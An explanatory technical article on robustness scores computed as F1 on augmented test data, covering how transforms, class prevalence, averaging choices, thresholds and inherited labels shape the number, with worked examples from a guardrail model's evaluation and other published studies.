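# Robustness scores computed as F1 on augmented synthetic data: what they measure and when they mislead

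## What the score is and how it is built

Augmented F1 measures how well a classifier handles altered inputs. Developers take test examples with known answers and use a program to change the form of each one, for example by adding typos, changing capitalization, paraphrasing text or adding noise to an image. They run the classifier on the altered examples, summarize its errors as a number between 0 and 1, and report that number as the model's robustness.

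Suppose a shop wants software that picks complaints out of its mail. One message in its test collection reads "The kettle leaks and I want my money back", and an employee has labelled it a complaint. A short program removes the capitals and swaps two letters, producing "the kettel leaks and i want my money back". The new version automatically keeps the original label. The classifier returns "not a complaint", so the scoring script counts a missed complaint. After a few thousand messages, the script computes the F1 score from its counts.

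The message the staff marked is a seed example. The letter-swapping program is a transform, which is a rule or model that changes an input's form and should leave its correct label unchanged. An augmentation pipeline consists of the seeds, the transforms, the rates at which the program applies them, and the rule for labelling the results. Developers keep the untouched messages as a clean set for comparison.

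### Terms and tallies

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set of labelled examples, and developers measure its performance on a test set of examples that they kept out of training. Data augmentation usually refers to a training technique. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to enlarge a training set artificially so that a model learns more from it. The paper's pipeline for image classifiers has settings for the share of computer-generated images in the training data, the chances that original and generated images are each repainted in the style of an artwork, and the strength of the repainting. An augmented test set uses the same kind of techniques to evaluate a classifier instead of training it.

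Robustness has no single definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish three meanings: a classifier's average accuracy on commonly corrupted inputs, the stability of its answers (right or wrong) under small changes, and its accuracy under the worst small change an adversary could tailor to it. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, want software that sorts medical papers by study design to still recognise a randomised trial when the disease and the drug change. Augmented F1 is an average-case measure of whether answers are correct, not whether they are stable.

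The score rests on four tallies. Call the class that the developer wants to catch the positive class; for the shop, that is complaints. A true positive (TP) is a complaint that the classifier flags and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an ordinary message that it flags by mistake, and a true negative (TN) is an ordinary message that it lets through. If the altered test set holds 40 complaints and 60 ordinary messages, and the classifier flags 32 of the complaints and 6 of the others, then TP = 32, FN = 8, FP = 6 and TN = 54. From these follow:

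- Precision, the share of flagged messages that are complaints: TP / (TP + FP) = 32/38, or 0.84.
- Recall, the share of complaints that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 32/40, or 0.80.
- The false-negative rate (FNR), the share of complaints that it misses: FN / (TP + FN) = 0.20.
- The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of ordinary messages that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 6/60, or 0.10.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 64/78, or 0.82.

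Prevalence is the share of positives in the test, 40% here. F1 changes with prevalence even when FPR and FNR stay the same. For tasks with many classes, developers either compute F1 for each class and average the results (macro-F1) or add up the counts from all classes and apply the formula once (micro-F1).

### The formal statement

Let P be the distribution that supplies labelled seeds (x, y), where x is an input and y is 1 for the positive class and 0 otherwise. Let T be a list of transforms t_1, …, t_k with weights w_1, …, w_k that sum to 1. To make one test example, draw (x, y) from P, pick transform t_i with probability w_i, and keep the pair (t_i(x), y). Call the distribution of such pairs Q_T. The augmented F1 of a classifier f is its F1 on Q_T:

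F1(f; Q_T) = 2 · Pr[f(x′) = 1 and y = 1] / (Pr[f(x′) = 1] + Pr[y = 1]), with (x′, y) drawn from Q_T.

This is the earlier formula with every count divided by the number of examples. There are TP + FP flagged inputs and TP + FN positives, which add up to 2TP + FP + FN. Each augmented example keeps its original label y. This assumes that the transforms don't change the correct label, and the formula doesn't account for cases where they do.

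Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness the same way, but with accuracy in place of F1. Their measure is the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, with weights intended to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. A developer who gives every transform the same weight is therefore assuming that they all occur equally often. Overall accuracy is the weighted mean of the accuracies on each transform, but F1 is a ratio whose denominator depends on the classifier's predictions, so pooling all the altered examples generally gives a different score from averaging the F1 scores of the separate transforms.

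If the developers trained f on a mixture of P and Q_T, the test is in-distribution even if all its examples are new, because the same process made part of the training set. Although a sentence full of misplaced capitals looks odd to a human reader, it is an ordinary input for a model trained on thousands like it. A high score then shows that the model has learned to handle this pipeline's output, but not that it can handle altered text in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) discouraged training on their test corruptions and asked researchers who did so to state it clearly.

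*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports such a test for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. During training, each of four families of small edits, such as a typo in the last word or a changed full stop, had a 50% chance of being applied to each example. The evaluation used the same four families and measured recall instead of F1. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, recall was 97.5% on clean text and between 93.8% and 98.0% on the edited versions. These results show that the training worked for these edits, but not how the probe would handle other kinds.

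### HiveTraceGuard-Pro

In many pipelines, the test transforms partly overlap with those used in training. A recent example is the guardrail model that Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Guardrail models classify requests to a language model, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. Their company, HiveTraceLab, released this one in September 2026 for Russian and English. It is small, at 0.6 billion parameters, and returns only a verdict, with no explanation.

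Its training set has 464,092 rows, of which 52,493 (11.3%) came from the team's augmentation stage. Of these, 13,764 are attack-style requests and their harmless counterparts. The other 38,729 are existing examples whose surface form was changed by one of eight transforms, and each keeps the label of its source. A separate count by origin gives 47,421 mechanically obfuscated rows, because some of the team's source collections already contained such text. The team applied the transforms to both safe and unsafe examples because the model could have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of harm if only the harmful ones were altered.

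The team built the test set from 450 benign and 345 harmful Russian requests, pairing subjects so that, for example, a harmful request about drugs has a benign counterpart about pharmacology. It applied eight transforms to each request, which produced 6,355 scored rows split almost equally among the transforms, so every w_i in the notation above is about one eighth. Because the rows come from only 795 texts, they provide less independent evidence than 6,355 unrelated requests would.

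| Where the transform occurs | Transforms | Training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test | random capitals, symbol insertion, symbol replacement, transliteration into Latin letters, wrong keyboard layout | 26,050 |
| Training only | leetspeak, invisible characters, phonetic spelling | 12,679 |
| Test only | all lower case, all upper case, informal rewriting | none |

Five of the eight test transforms also occur in training, where they account for two thirds of the obfuscated rows. The other three are held-out transforms, which the team used only for testing, although all lower case and all upper case closely resemble random capitals.

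Oblakov and colleagues report a "robustness-augmented harm-F1" of 0.852 as their primary internal augmented result. The score is F1 on the altered requests, with "unsafe" as the positive class. The model caught 2,417 of the 2,756 harmful rows, missed 339 and flagged 500 of the 3,599 benign ones, so F1 is 4,834 / 5,673. The team also consulted this test set during development when deciding which changes to keep, and warns that this may make results on it optimistic. The model's weights are public, but the training corpus, test sets and evaluation code are not, so outsiders cannot recompute the score.

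### The choices that fix the number

The name "robustness score" doesn't specify which P and T were used to compute it. The seeds determine the language, subject matter and difficulty of the examples generated from them, and a transform adds topics the seeds lack only if it was designed to. Ming and colleagues built a transform that does this. It finds drugs, diseases, body parts and similar terms in a medical abstract and replaces them with synonyms or with different concepts of the same type. They reasoned that a case-control study of colorectal cancer would still be a case-control study if the cancer were in the bladder.

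The score depends as much on how heavily the text is altered as on the kind of alteration. Ming and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the terms they found. For their main test, they replaced all of the terms with different concepts and also randomly deleted, inserted and swapped words. They call F1 on the resulting text "robust accuracy". At this harshest setting, the micro-F1 of their baseline model fell from 0.668 to 0.573. When synonyms replaced 30% of the terms, the curves of the four models they compared partly overlapped, so that test alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one model over another. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed this problem in their ImageNet-C benchmark by fixing the range of strengths in advance. It applies 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity.

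Studies that agree on a list of transforms can still implement them differently. "Add typos" can mean swapping neighbouring letters or hitting an adjacent key, once per sentence or once per word. Tran (2026) describes a shared library of 68 text transforms in the IBM Research paper *perturber*. Tran observes that each study writes its own versions, and that small differences between them make robustness numbers hard to compare directly across studies. The order of transforms also matters when a pipeline applies several to one input. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", but Tran notes that the reverse order gives a different result.

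Labels and class mix are easier to overlook because a developer can set both without making a deliberate choice. Usually each altered row keeps the label of its seed, as in the kettle example. This requires no new labelling and is right whenever the transform does what its designer intended. Ming and colleagues concede that their harshest setting can damage readability, but they hold that it preserves the study design and therefore the label. The class mix of the altered set usually depends on which seeds the developer chose to transform. In the test of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 43% of the altered rows are harmful because of how the team assembled its pairs, so this share is not an estimate of how often real users send harmful requests.

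The last step is to combine the results into one score. Oblakov and colleagues pool the rows of all eight transforms and apply the formula once. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), which presents a text classifier, instead computes macro-F1 on each of nine altered test sets and reports the mean under the heading "joint robustness". Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rates on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, so that inherently hard corruptions do not dominate the average.

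They also offer a second version that measures how far a model's performance falls from its own clean performance, and the two versions gave different results. By the first measure, where lower is better, the newer network ResNet-50 scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. By the second, robustness seemed if anything to have worsened from AlexNet to ResNet-50. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images largely because it made fewer mistakes on all images. Augmented F1, as developers usually report it, is like the first measure in that it doesn't adjust for clean performance, so it reflects a model's general competence as well as its robustness.

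### Where the practice appears, and its appeal

Guardrail developers commonly augment their training data in this way. *AprielGuard* (2025), from ServiceNow's SLAM Lab, describes an 8-billion-parameter guardrail whose training data was augmented with character noise, typos, leetspeak, paraphrases and reordered sentences "to enhance model robustness". The lab evaluated it on public benchmarks and its own datasets.

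The testing library Deepchecks includes a ready-made check for image models, *RobustnessReport*, which computes a model's metrics on the original data and on an augmented copy, and can fail the model if the metrics drop by more than a chosen amount. If the user specifies no transforms, the check uses a default set, which according to Deepchecks' *Robustness Report* includes changes of brightness and contrast, small shifts and rotations, and shifts of colour. The check inserts its transforms into the same software object that the dataset already uses for augmentation, and it accepts transforms from Albumentations and imgaug, two libraries that developers also use to augment training images. A user can therefore easily test a model on the same transforms it was trained on, and would have to take some care to avoid doing so.

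LangTest, an open-source library for language models, combines testing and data augmentation in a loop. It generates test cases such as "i live in berlin." from "I live in Berlin.", keeps the expected answer, and reports the model's pass rate for each kind of change. John Snow Labs' *LangTest* explains that the library can then generate extra training examples, with the most for the kinds of change the model handled worst. The user retrains the model on them and runs the same tests again. John Snow Labs' *Building Responsible Language Models with the LangTest Library* states that the "same method" generates tests and training data. It warns users to generate new examples for training, because reusing the test cases would cause leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model through its training data, and would inflate the scores. This keeps the test sentences out of the training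 data, but both sets still use the same transforms, so the second test is in-distribution by design, in the sense used above.

Developers like scores of this kind because real users make typos and ignore capitals, and a clean test set may contain neither. An altered test set can also separate systems that perform similarly on clean data. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, three classifiers trained on half the training data had macro-F1 scores of 69.8, 70.8 and 69.8 out of 100 on the unchanged test set, but averaged 51.5, 63.2 and 69.8 over the nine altered ones.

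The score is also quick to compute and repeatable. The rule-based transforms in Tran's library take a median of 23.8 microseconds per call. At that rate, a computer could make as many altered rows as the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test contains in under a fifth of a second. Given the same random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices, unrelated to seed examples), all 63 rule-based transforms that Tran checked returned identical output on every repeat. A team can therefore rerun the test on each new version of a model and know that any change in the score comes from the model. Paraphrases and other rewrites that call a language model are slower, and Tran does not promise identical output for them.

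The largest saving from augmentation is in labelling. Collecting several thousand real messages with real typos would mean finding them, getting permission to use them and paying people to read them, while an augmentation pipeline reuses existing labels. For training data, *Choosing Augmentations for Model Generalization*, from the image library Albumentations, recommends collecting more labelled examples from the conditions the model will face if possible, and using augmentation when that is too expensive or too slow, or when those conditions can't be foreseen.

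## How F1 turns errors into one number

F1 depends on a classifier's false negative rate (FNR), its false positive rate (FPR), and the prevalence of positives in the test set. Prevalence can change F1 more than the transforms do.

### Error rates and prevalence

Write p for prevalence. Out of all the test examples, a share p(1 − FNR) are true positives, p · FNR are false negatives and (1 − p) · FPR are false positives. Putting these into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

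F1 = 2p(1 − FNR) / (p(2 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR).

Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, use the same formula with recall in place of 1 − FNR. Dividing top and bottom by p makes the effect of the class mix easier to see:

F1 = 2(1 − FNR) / (2 − FNR + r · FPR), where p is the fraction of examples that are positive and r = (1 − p) / p is the number of negatives per positive.

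In the denominator of F1, the FPR is multiplied by r, the ratio of negatives to positives. In a balanced test, r is 1. When one example in a hundred is positive, r is 99, so an FPR of 0.1 adds 9.9 to a denominator that would otherwise be at most 2.

The shop's complaint filter had an FNR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.10. The tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) used the same two rates and varied only the prevalence, and F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016. The table shows some of the prevalence values, along with the F1 of a rule that flags every input.

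| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.667 |
| 20% | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

The table is consistent with the common remark that F1 ignores true negatives, because that remark refers to counts rather than the rates in the table. Baygin and colleagues also held the counts at 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives while raising the true negatives from 0 to 10,000, and F1 stayed at 0.900. The classifier flagged none of the added negatives, so its FPR fell from 1 to 0.001. If new negatives are like the old ones, the classifier flags some of them too, and F1 falls.

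At low prevalence, a few extra false positives can change F1 a lot. HiveTraceGuard-Pro also classifies chatbot replies, and only 61 of the 945 replies in its Russian test are harmful. Oblakov and colleagues scored these replies with two testing programs that ran the same model in slightly different ways. One run had fifteen more false positives and one more miss than the other. Its FPR was only slightly higher, at 0.043 instead of 0.026, but its F1 was 0.671 instead of 0.756.

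### The score for flagging everything

A rule that labels every input positive has an FNR of 0 and an FPR of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that a classifier with no information about the labels maximizes its expected F1 by labeling every input positive, however rare positives are. If such a classifier flags a random share q of the inputs, its precision is about p and its recall is about q, so its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q. The last column of the table is therefore the highest F1 that a classifier can expect without any skill.

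In the HiveTraceGuard-Pro tests, 7.5% of the clean requests are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.14. On the altered requests, 43% of which are harmful, flagging everything would score about 0.605. The model's augmented F1 of 0.852 should be compared with that score rather than with zero. On a set that contains only attacks, flagging everything scores 1.0, as Oblakov and colleagues point out about one of their own test sets. F1 on such a set depends only on recall and is usually higher than it, so a guardrail model that misses one attack in ten has a recall of 0.9 but an F1 of 0.947.

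Results on the XSafety benchmark are an extreme example of this. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety to measure how often chatbots give unsafe replies, using 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages that cover 14 kinds of safety problem. Oblakov and colleagues used the English version for a different task, in which 35 guardrail models label text as safe or unsafe. Four of the models had an FPR of 0.95 or more. Three of these had F1 scores of 0.960, 0.730 and 0.717, while the best of the other 31 models scored 0.675. HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored 0.621.

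The model with the top F1, 0.960, had an FPR of 1.000, meaning that it flagged every benign row. When FPR is 1, F1 cannot exceed 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of rows that are harmful, so at least 92% of the rows this model labelled must have been harmful. A program that printed "unsafe" for every one of those rows would have scored at least 0.96. The fourth of the high-FPR models also flagged every benign row but scored only 0.562, which at this share of harmful rows means that it missed more than half of the harmful ones.

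Oblakov and colleagues did not use F1 for their overall ranking of the 35 models. For each dataset with both classes, they took the harmonic mean of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, which is zero for a model that flags every benign example.

### Clean and lower-cased requests

In one of the HiveTraceGuard-Pro results, altered text seems easier than clean text. The team scored the model on all its clean requests, on the smaller set of clean requests used as seeds for the transforms, and on lower-cased versions of those seeds.

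| Requests | Harmful | Benign | FNR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 345 | 4,234 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.889 |
| Lower-cased | about 345 | about 450 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.955 |
| Clean seeds only | 345 | 450 | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.946 |

Both of the model's error rates are higher on the lower-cased requests than on the clean ones, but so is its F1. Someone who compared only the first two F1 scores would therefore wrongly conclude that the model handles lower-case text better than ordinary text. The model missed 14 harmful clean requests and flagged 69 benign ones, giving an F1 of 662/745. On the lower-cased requests it missed about 16 and flagged about 15, giving 658/689. The clean set produced more false alarms at half the rate because it has more than nine times as many benign requests.

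Applying the lower-cased error rates to the clean set's class mix removes this effect. The 4,234 benign requests would produce about 140 false alarms at an FPR of 0.033, and F1 would be about 0.81. Conversely, applying the clean error rates to a set with only 450 benign requests would give an F1 of about 0.97. Clean text has the higher F1 with either class mix.

However, both calculations assume that the benign requests in the two sets are equally easy, and they aren't. The team matched the 450 benign seeds by subject to harmful requests. The model flagged 24 of these seeds in their clean form, or 5.3%. By subtraction, it flagged 45 of the remaining 3,784 benign requests, or 1.2%. So the clean set's low FPR comes mostly from benign requests that have no lower-cased version in the test.

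The fair comparison is between the lower-cased requests and their own seeds. The model made about nine fewer false alarms and about two more misses on the lower-cased requests than on those seeds, and F1 rose from 0.946 to 0.955. Having fewer benign requests accounts for about +0.08 of the overall gap between 0.889 and 0.955, having harder ones for about −0.02, and the lower-casing itself for about +0.01. The effect of lower-casing is too small to show that it helps the model.

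How much damage the transforms appear to do also depends on the baseline. The augmented F1 of 0.852 is less than 0.04 below the 0.889 for all clean requests, but 0.09 below the 0.946 that the same seeds scored before alteration. Oblakov and colleagues print the 0.889 beside the per-transform scores, note that FNR is easier to compare across those rows than FPR or F1, and report the seed-only results separately.

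### Recomputing F1 at a common prevalence

The adjustment made above by hand has a general form. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference prevalence p₀ and multiply the number of false positives by

p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

before computing precision and F1. Recall stays as it was. For the lower-cased requests, moving from 43% to the clean set's 7.5% multiplies the 15 false alarms by 9.4, which gives the 0.81 found earlier.

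Calibrated F1 comes from researchers at the payments company Worldline, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change greatly from day to day. A fall in F1 might mean that the fraud detector has become worse or only that there was less fraud that day, and calibrated F1 helps to tell these apart. The researchers tested calibration on a related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, using a set of card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The results closely matched the average from repeatedly discarding random examples until the classes had the desired proportions.

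On four datasets with fewer than 1% positive examples, Siblini and colleagues found that scores calibrated to a prevalence p₀ of 50% ranked models quite differently from the ordinary scores. They advise keeping p₀ close to a realistic value, because p₀ determines how heavily false positives count. Calibration corrects only for the number of negatives, so it wouldn't have revealed that the benign seeds were harder than the other benign requests.

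### Positive-class, macro and pooled F1

Two developers with identical predictions can report different F1 scores. On the altered requests, Oblakov and colleagues report an F1 of 0.852 for the unsafe class and a macro-F1 of 0.866. Macro-F1 is the average of the unsafe-class F1 and the safe-class F1, which is 0.881 by their counts. If "micro-F1" pools the counts of both classes, it equals accuracy, which is 0.868 on these rows. All three scores are correct, but readers can't tell which one a table reports if its column is labeled only "F1".

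The choice of positive class can matter much more than it does here. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 40 true positives, 10 misses, 20 false alarms and 930 true negatives. F1 is 0.727 when the rare class is positive and 0.984 when the common class is.

Pooling clean and altered requests raises macro-F1 from 0.866 to 0.898. Most of the added rows are benign clean requests that the model handles easily, which raises F1 for the safe class. F1 for the unsafe class, computed from the same counts, rises only from 0.852 to 0.856.

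The gaps can widen with more than two classes. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, micro-F1 is 0.890 and macro-F1 is 0.707, because the classifier does poorly on a class that makes up 5% of the examples. Weighting the average by class size gives 0.888, which obscures the poor performance on that class almost as much as micro-F1 does.

Developers often choose macro-F1 because their classes are unequal in size, but *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) found that papers rarely explain how it is supposed to help with this imbalance. Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, but it still changes with prevalence because each class's precision depends on the number of examples in the other classes. Macro recall, the average of the recalls for each class, does not change with prevalence. With two classes it is the average of 1 − FNR and 1 − FPR, which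 is 0.972 for all the clean requests above, 0.960 for the lower-cased ones and 0.953 for the clean seeds. It ranks the full clean set first without any adjustment, but like calibrated F1 it does not distinguish easy benign requests from hard ones.

Macro-F1 also has two formulas. The first averages the F1 scores of the individual classes. The second averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second is never lower than the first and can exceed it by up to 0.5. One of their examples is a classifier that labels only 200 of 10,200 inputs correctly. Its precision is about 0.01 for one class and 1 for the other, and its recall is the reverse, so both averages are about 0.5. The classifier scores 0.020 under the first formula and 0.505 under the second.

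The two formulas can also rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, which Oblakov and colleagues use, and ask researchers to at least state which one they computed.

### Fixed and tuned thresholds

Most classifiers produce a number for each input, and the developer picks a threshold above which the input counts as positive. HiveTraceGuard-Pro returns whichever of the words "safe" and "unsafe" has the higher score, which amounts to a fixed threshold at a probability of 0.5. Other developers search for the threshold that gives the highest F1.

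Lipton and colleagues showed that the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. This holds if the classifier's scores are true probabilities, so that 30% of the inputs with a score of 0.3 are positive. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged inputs and actual positives. Flagging one more input with score s adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the F1 reached so far. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should therefore flag every input that scores above 0.4.

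The decision about an input therefore depends on the other inputs in the test. Lipton and colleagues describe an input with a probability of 0.1. The F1-maximising rule flags it if it has the highest score in its batch. But in a large batch where every other input has a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about one third, so the rule does not flag it.

This matters for augmented F1 because a transform can make a classifier's predictions less certain, which lowers both the best achievable F1 and the threshold that achieves it. A developer who retunes the threshold on the altered rows is reporting what Ma and colleagues call the best-threshold F1, which measures how well the classifier still ranks positives above negatives. A filter in use normally applies one threshold to all its inputs, with no label marking the ones that contain typos. F1 at a threshold fixed in advance is therefore closer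 to what its users would get.

Tuning the threshold makes little difference overall for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Oblakov and colleagues searched for a single better threshold across their three development sets and found one at 0.532, which changed mean macro-F1 by less than 0.001. Tuning a separate threshold for each set raised macro-F1 by 0.061 on the small set of chatbot replies, but by at most 0.003 on the others.

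Tuned thresholds can also overfit. When positives are rare, a threshold that flags only the top-scoring example has perfect precision if that example happens to be positive, which can give it the highest F1 on the tuning data. Lipton and colleagues simulated this with classifiers that assigned random scores to a million examples in each run. Flagging every example was always the best policy, but at low prevalence the tuned thresholds flagged only a small fraction of them.

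Macro-F1 can hide the opposite failure. Lipton and colleagues tuned thresholds for a system that assigns medical papers subject terms from a list of 26,853. For some very rare terms the classifier had learned nothing useful, so the way to maximise F1 was to assign them freely. The system assigned several such terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test papers. The F1 for "Platypus" was close to zero, but one term among thousands hardly affects macro-F1, which averages over all terms.

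### When F1 is a suitable summary

The usual argument for F1 is that a classifier can have high accuracy without detecting anything. Baygin and colleagues describe a test with 100 positives among 10,000 cases. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990 and an F1 of 0. A screening model that finds 80 of the positives but raises 495 false alarms has a lower accuracy of 0.949 and a higher F1 of 0.237. F1 ranks the two sensibly because it leaves out true negatives, which make up most of the cases.

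Siblini and colleagues point out that when negatives are abundant, a tiny false positive rate can still mean that most alerts are false, and someone has to work through them. Precision compares false alerts with correct ones, which is closer to what a fraud analyst sees. They also note that sensitivity to prevalence isn't always a flaw, since rare cases are harder to find. A developer who knows the prevalence in use and tests at that prevalence has good reason to want a score that reflects it.

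Many augmented test sets don't meet that condition. Of the altered HiveTraceGuard-Pro requests, 43% are harmful, so there is no large mass of easy negatives that F1 would leave out. The model has an FPR of 0.139 and an FNR of 0.123 on these requests. If only 1% of them were harmful and these rates held, F1 would be 0.11 instead of 0.852, and about 94% of the flagged requests would be benign.

F1 also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which suits only some uses. Baygin and colleagues compared five thresholds for one classifier, assuming that a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1, 0.738, but also the highest cost, while the one chosen to catch at least 95% of positives had the lowest F1, 0.515, and the lowest cost.

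F1 is more reliable when a developer compares two versions of a model on the same rows, because prevalence is then the same for both. Equal scores can still come from different errors. Oblakov and colleagues ran the altered requests through both of their testing programs and got F1 scores of 0.852 and 0.853. The second run had 25 fewer false alarms but 15 more misses, and these differences almost cancelled out. Lipton and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall separately where possible. For augmented tests, reporting FPR and FNR also lets readers put them into the formula with the prevalence of their own traffic.

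## Whether transformed examples keep their labels

Each altered example inherits its seed's label, and augmented F1 counts any prediction that differs from that label as an error. In most pipelines, nobody has read the altered example to check that the label still fits. If the seed's label was wrong, every copy's label is wrong too, so applying eight transforms to one mislabelled seed produces eight mislabelled rows.

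Whether a transform preserves labels depends on the task. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, note that inserting random words generally doesn't affect a text's topic, but does change the label if the task is to judge grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes a sentence's label even though it keeps the meaning. The disease swaps of Ming and colleagues, by contrast, changed the meaning but not the label.

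### Three possible outcomes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, "The waiter brought hot soup" entails "The soup was not cold". A program that swaps synonyms may replace "hot" with "spicy", which is a synonym in another sense. Spicy soup can be cold, so the correct label is now neutral, but the pair keeps the label "entailment". Changing a number can also make the label wrong. "At least four people are waiting" entails "At least three people are waiting", but if "three" becomes "five", the correct label is neutral.

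Paraphrasing can also make labels wrong in toxicity detection. Suppose a language model rewrites "Shut up, you pathetic idiot" as "I would prefer that you stopped talking". The new sentence has no insult but keeps the label "toxic", so a classifier that correctly predicts "non-toxic" is scored as having made a false negative.

A transform can also damage a text so badly that no label is right. Morris and colleagues print film reviews altered by a program called TextFooler, and these fragments illustrate the three outcomes:

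| Original | Altered | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "this could be a passable date film" | "this could be a presentable date film" | Survives |
| "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Changes from positive to negative |
| "which forces us to confront what's possible" | "which vigour we to confronted what's possible" | Unclear |

A changed prediction shows a weakness in the classifier only in the first case. In the second, the developer should correct the label or drop the row. In the third, the only sensible choice is to drop the row, since the developer would learn nothing from either answer.

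### How wrong labels limit F1

Suppose a test has 1,000 altered messages, of which 400 inherited the label "toxic". The paraphraser has removed the offence from 40 of these. A perfect classifier, which judges every altered message correctly, gets the following counts:

| Inherited label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (400) | 360 | 40 |
| Not toxic (600) | 0 | 600 |

Its F1 is 720/760, or 0.947, and it appears to have an FNR of 10% although it made no mistakes.

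More generally, let a be the share of inherited positives that are now really negative, and b the share of inherited negatives that are now really positive. The perfect classifier has an apparent FNR of a and an apparent FPR of b. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2(1 − a) / (2 − a + r · b),

where r is again the number of negatives per positive. The table shows the resulting ceiling for tests in which 40% or 5% of the rows inherited a positive label.

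| Wrong labels | Ceiling at 40% positive | Ceiling at 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of positives | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 10% of negatives | 0.930 | 0.513 |
| 10% of both | 0.878 | 0.474 |

Label errors among the positives lower the F1 ceiling by the same amount whatever the class mix. Errors among the negatives lower it much more when positives are rare, because r multiplies them. Paraphrasing probably removes offences more often than it creates them, so most of its label errors would be among the positives. Typos can also create offences, for example by turning "duck" into a swear word.

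The ceiling applies only to a classifier that is always right. In the first example, if a model scores 0.97, its predictions must match some of the wrong labels.

A model can learn to do this if its training data contains the same errors. Suppose the developers also used the paraphraser to make training data, and that it tends to turn insults into sentences beginning "I would prefer that you". These sentences carry the label "toxic" in both training and test, so the model learns to flag them. If it is right about everything else, it compares with the correct classifier as follows:

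| Classifier | F1 with inherited labels | F1 after correcting the 40 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Learned the labelling error | 1.000 | 0.947 |

The worse model ranks first when scored against the inherited labels, although in use it would flag people for making polite requests. It can rank first only if the labelling errors follow a pattern that the model can recognise. If the errors are random, a model can't learn to predict them, so the ceiling applies to every model, apart from lucky guesses.

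### What human audits have found

The size of these effects depends on how often transforms change labels, which researchers estimate by asking people to compare original and altered texts. In 2020, Morris and colleagues audited TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap words for synonyms until a classifier mislabels the text. For each combination of program and dataset, the researchers randomly picked 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The ratings measured agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the changes "preserve the original meaning". The researchers proposed 4, or "agree", as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

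The wording of the question affects the ratings. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and Morris and colleagues observe that people tend to call texts similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. The workers also disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common rating on average.

The team then made TextFooler stricter about which synonyms it could use and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4, and TextFooler's success rate against a BERT classifier fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Much of the classifier's apparent fragility therefore came from changes that the stricter rules excluded. Some of those changes were probably acceptable, so the drop overstates how many of the original successes were invalid.

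Low-quality examples may also harm training. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell slightly when the team added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the training data, but rose slightly when they added 825 examples from the stricter version. The two sets differed in size as well as quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

These ratings are probably worse than an ordinary augmentation pipeline would get. TextFooler keeps changing words until the classifier's answer changes, which can happen because the text's meaning has changed. A pipeline that applies each transform without checking the classifier's output doesn't select for such cases.

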